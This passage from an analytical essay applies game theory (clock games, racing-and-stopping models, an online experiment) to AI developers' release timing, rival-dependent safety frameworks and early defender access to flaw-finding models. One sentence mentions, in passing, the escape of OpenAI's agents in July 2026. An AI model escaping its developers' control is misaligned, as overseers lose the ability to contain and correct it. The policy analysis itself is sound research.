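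The delay may matter less than that comparison suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, rivals have gained hardly any extra time to wait. Anthropic also delayed the start of a training run, whereas a player in a clock game holds back something she could already use.

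Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says they echoed Amodei's concerns. Amodei's essay may have affected when OpenAI published its proposal, but not the idea behind it, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits the week before. OpenAI's latest pause dated from September, and neither Lotz nor Constantin reports that OpenAI announced a new delay to match Anthropic's. Any change in rivals' training plans would take months to show in their release dates.

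### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs before they will train or release it. Some of these rules depend on what competitors do, so one developer's careless release could permit another's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers the case in which a rival develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, but only under these conditions:

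- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done so.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

If two developers both followed the last condition, they could not get into the worst kind of race, in which they take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its standards above the other's. But both could still lower their standards to just above those of a third developer that followed no such rule. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to release anything sooner. It would shorten the wait only if unfinished safeguards were holding a model back.

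Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. That version allowed for looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme. The October 2024 version added that if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US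 government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reports that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to *TIME*, the company now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

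A promise that applies only to the leader works only if developers know who is leading. Rivals keep their best systems private, so a developer may be nearly as unsure of its place as Ruth was. If two developers were about level and both had made this promise, each might believe the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay. Anthropic can still delay in other circumstances under its promise, and in November it put off its next training run without saying it was in the lead.

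Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a rival's progress could instead lead OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI promises to do this, and to help the rival, if the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would have to decide whether the rival was close enough and safe enough.

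## Choosing what to make public in order to change the timing

What developers know about one another affects when they release and whether promises like Anthropic's are effective. A developer or a regulator can change what developers know by revealing that one of them is ready, has released, or has stopped. Economists have modelled what happens when AI developers can see each other stop, but the conclusions about readiness and releases are inferred from the general theory of clock games.

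### News that the moment has come

In the invented example with six developers and three early places, each developer waits 22.9 days if the news that customers are ready takes 90 days to reach all six. If customers instead talk openly and the news reaches all six within ten days, Brunnermeier and Morgan's formula gives a wait of less than four hours, and the third release comes about four days after the turning point instead of two months. If a regulator announced the news to everyone at once, all six would release immediately.

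A developer has no reason to make that announcement itself. It can release quietly and be sure of a place if any are left, but an announcement would make six developers rush for three places. The news would have to come from customers, journalists or a regulator. If a regulator learned it in confidence and told nobody, the developers would wait as long as before.

News about a developer's progress can make its rivals act sooner or later. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy slows a patent race, which suggests that firms hurry when they learn that a rival is close and relax when they learn that it is far behind. Tan makes a similar argument about the race to artificial general intelligence. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years from deployment, the leader can take its time over safety. But if it shows that the leader has nearly finished, the firm that is behind may deploy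 an unsafe system first, in self-defence. Tan does not derive this argument from the model.

### News of a release

Developers cannot hide a public release, so the wait that matters in this example is the first developer's 18.5 days.

A regulator could let rivals hear about a release sooner by requiring advance notice. If only one developer had to announce its release 30 days ahead, its rivals would release before it. If every developer had to give the same notice, rivals who heard an announcement could not release first, so developers would rush to announce instead.

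A short notice period would then not change the date of the first release. With two weeks' notice, the first developer would announce 4.5 days after getting its signal and release 18.5 days after the signal, as it would without a notice period. With 30 days' notice, it would announce as soon as it got the signal, and the first release would come 11.5 days later than without a notice period. This assumes that developers do not reserve dates by announcing releases before their signals arrive.

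### When a delay is worth having

The waiting in Ruth's game did not make the company more valuable. She sold a share worth 13.5 for 24.5, so her buyer overpaid by 11. If she had waited longer, her buyer would have lost more. Public news that ends the waiting protects such buyers, so it makes sense to want a bubble to burst early.

Waiting before a release can give a developer time to make its system safer. Tan assumes that the chance of a system being unsafe falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. If that chance halved every 30 days, a developer that spent a 22.9-day wait on testing would cut the risk by 41 percent. If faster news narrowed the window of awareness from 90 days to 50, the wait would be 4.8 days and would cut the risk by only about 10 percent. So the kind of publicity that protects buyers in a bubble could expose the users of an AI product to more risk.

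The benefit of delaying a release depends on how the developer spends the time. In a clock game, making a model cheaper or more powerful raises the payoff from waiting in the same way as making it safer. Meanwhile, customers go without a product that may already be safe. Delaying a release also does nothing about dangers inside the laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### A danger that everyone shares

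Tan's argument about equally shared catastrophes implies that developers won't use the time for safety, even if a mistake could ruin them too.

Suppose two firms are racing to deploy a system that has a 60 percent chance of being safe. The first to deploy pays $10 billion to do so and wins $100 billion if the system is safe. The second wins nothing. If the system is unsafe, each firm loses $200 billion. On average, the first firm then loses $30 billion (60 − 80 − 10) and the second loses $80 billion. Going first is $50 billion better, and this would still be true if an unsafe system cost each firm $2 trillion. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region" because the firms race to deploy something they expect to lose money on.

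A bigger danger can speed up the race. If the first firm thinks its rival's system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, it expects to lose $100 billion by letting the rival go first. The advantage of going first then rises to $70 billion, and a larger catastrophe would raise it further.

But this compares only going first with going second. If neither firm deploys, neither loses anything. A firm that expected its rival to hold back would prefer zero to an expected loss of $30 billion, and would hold back too. The size of the danger matters to that firm, because if a catastrophe cost it only $50 billion, it would expect to gain $30 billion by deploying and would go ahead. Tan's result therefore applies to a firm that believes its rival is about to deploy, and not to every race with a shared danger. Whether a firm believes this depends partly on what it can see of its rival.

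### Stopping when rivals can see it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why stopping together is so difficult.

In the model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and this risk can rise as the leading technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

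If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point at which it would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. Beyond that point, pulling ahead of a stationary rival no longer earns enough to justify the danger. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and, now alone in the race, will want to stop as well. The leading firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

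The two are far apart in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Better technology raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percent. The hazard rate of a disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, reaching 80 percent after about 3.5 years, which is the limit. A firm whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 years, because by then it would have few customers left to win.

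Being able to see each other stop does not make the firms safe, because they may still go all the way to the limit. With these numbers, the chance of a disaster is 78 percent by the time they reach the limit, compared with 44 percent at the monopolist's stopping point. Fudenberg and Koh chose the hazard rates for illustration and do not estimate the real danger from AI.

The problem gets worse if a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because its rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, both firms racing forever can be an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

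When news travels fast, both firms stop, but each would like to stop second and finish slightly ahead. A firm that holds out gains only the progress it makes before it hears that the other has stopped, and every extra day of joint racing hurts both, so they hold out only briefly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the average delay in the news is short, the expected overshoot past the limit is at most roughly proportional to that delay.

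If stopping does not end the danger, however, a firm stops only if going further would make the danger grow quickly enough. A high but constant risk gives it no reason to stop. Raising the risk by the same amount at every stage prolongs the race, because the firm then has less of a future to protect.

### Doubting whether a rival will stop

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be the kind of firm that keeps going whatever happens. In their illustration, the hazard rate is 100 percent a year, a year's progress raises a firm's own profit by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. The danger is so high that two firms that trusted each other would stop at once.

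If news of a stop takes two years on average, there are three zones of trust:

- **Low trust.** If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent, both race until disaster strikes.
- **Medium trust.** Between about 9 and 17 percent, two willing firms may both stop at once, or both may race forever. Either is an equilibrium.
- **High trust.** Above about 17 percent, racing forever becomes unlikely. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing to stop, two willing firms both race forever at most about 4 percent of the time.

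Faster news does not always help, because speeding it up can first rule out an early stop and only later make one possible again. The table shows each plan's expected payoff, in years of current profit, for a firm that thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Stop now, expecting a willing rival to do the same | Keep racing until there is proof that the rival stopped | Stop first, while the rival waits for proof | Race forever |
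|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

With a 40-month delay, waiting for proof takes so long that a firm does better to stop on trust, so two willing firms can stop together. With a 12-month delay, each prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops. Neither will go first, because it would do better by racing forever. With a 4-month delay, a willing rival would respond quickly enough to make going first worthwhile. In this example, the firms can no longer stop together on trust once the delay falls below about 28 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile once it falls below about seven.

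This effect occurs only in a narrow range of the model. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, faster news leaves the firms without any early stop only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below that range, the firms would not have stopped together even with slower news, and above it, going first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop breaks down. The percentages depend on the assumed danger and profits, so they are a poor guide to how much trust real developers need.

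A stop is also harder to verify in practice than in the model, where news of a stop is conclusive when it arrives. Anthropic itself announced its delay in November 2026, so rivals heard at once. But an announcement alone does not prove that a company has stopped, because a developer can postpone its largest training run and continue other research.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Anthropic's delay was also temporary, whereas stopping is permanent in *Racing to Ruin*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up, slow down or pause whenever they like. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, more slowly than a racing firm, and disaster becomes possible only when deployed models get ahead of that research.

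Each firm's newest models stay hidden until it deploys them. If that takes a year, a firm can race for a year before its rival notices. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't catch up.

How long models can stay hidden without ruining such a slowdown depends on the danger. For the table, suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. The hazard rate is constant whenever deployed models are ahead of safety research.

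| Hazard rate when models are ahead of safety research | Longest time models can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | No slowdown holds, however short the time |
| 6% a year | 10 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any length of time |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater shared danger makes restraint easier to sustain, though Tan's model might suggest the opposite. The results differ because Tan's firms can only go first or second, while Fudenberg and Koh's can also hold back together.

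Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside group such as METR keep evaluators inside the company. In this model, earlier disclosure never makes a slowdown harder, because neither firm suspects the other of being unable to stop. But it doesn't guarantee a slowdown, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium however quickly they learn about each other.

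### Watching a rival take risks

People who can see their rivals may copy carelessness as well as restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing technology companies online, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Before each choice, both players could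 see the other's last choice and how far each had got.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The first result also counts slightly against Tan's proposal to make whoever deploys an unsafe system bear more of the cost, although a game played for points is weak evidence about large companies.

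The main findings came from exploratory analysis done afterwards. When a player was level with her rival and had just made a safe choice, the odds that her next choice would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made an unsafe one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead lowered her odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The same estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised those odds for a player who had just made an unsafe choice when her rival had made a safe one.

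These are associations, so they do not show that one player's unsafe choice caused the other's. Everyone in the experiment could see their rival's choices, so the results don't show whether hiding them would have made people more careful. Researchers could find out by running the game both with moves hidden and with moves visible, as Brunnermeier and Morgan did with theirs.

### Giving defenders the model first

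A developer can also show a new system to only some people. *The Oracle's Gambit* examines this choice for models that find security flaws in software. The developer chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model before everyone else, including attackers, gets it. During those weeks, attackers have only the previous generation.

Defenders need the head start because they have more to do. They have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backward from a released patch. At the success rates the paper assigns to Claude Mythos Preview, a defender working on a single flaw ships a patch after about ten weeks on average, while an attacker with the same model is ready after about seven. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly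 12 weeks.

Giving the new model to both sides at once helps defenders very little. In the paper's calculations, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos raises attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and leaves defenders about as well off as before. Withholding the model from both sides gives defenders no advantage either. They gain when their model is better than the one the attackers have.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best early-access window in the main calculation is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Across all the model generations studied, some period of early access is best in 80 to 95 percent of calculations that randomly varied the success rates.

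The direction of this result is more believable than the number of days. The success rates come from a panel of experts all simulated by the language model GPT-5.1, and the paper assumes a figure for the harm from delay because there are no public data on it. The best window is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix instead of two.

Early access seems to have been useful. Mozilla, which had access to Mythos under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any general release of the model. That was about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

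The model's most important limitation is that it includes only one developer. If another company releases an equally capable system to the public, attackers can use it, and the defenders' head start ends. A developer can give defenders 168 days only if its rivals are at least that far behind or also hold back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which raised similar concerns about hacking, was out by 8 September 2026, 154 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

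### The predictions side by side

| What is revealed | To whom | Predicted effect | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are ready for a new product | All developers | They wait less and have less time for testing | Several developers have finished products and compete for a few early places |
| A rival is far from finishing | The leading developer | It can take longer over safety | The monitoring is reliable |
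| A rival has nearly finished | A developer that is behind | It may deploy an unsafe system first | Second place is worth almost nothing |
| A developer has released | Its rivals | Those with finished products follow at once | The release shows that customers are ready, and few early places remain |
| A developer has stopped, with the news arriving at once | Its rival | Neither goes past a fixed limit, which may still be dangerous | Stops are permanent, and each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly |
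| A developer has stopped, with the news arriving late | Its rival | They overshoot the limit or race forever; at low trust, faster news can break up a joint stop | Stops are permanent, and the news is conclusive when it comes |
| Progress on models not yet deployed | Its rival | A joint slowdown becomes possible at lower levels of danger | A firm that sees its rival racing will race too |
| A developer has taken a risk | Its rival | The rival probably takes more risks as well | The association in the online experiment reflects cause and effect |
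| A new model, before its general release | Defenders only | Attacks become less frequent | No rival releases an equally capable model in the meantime |
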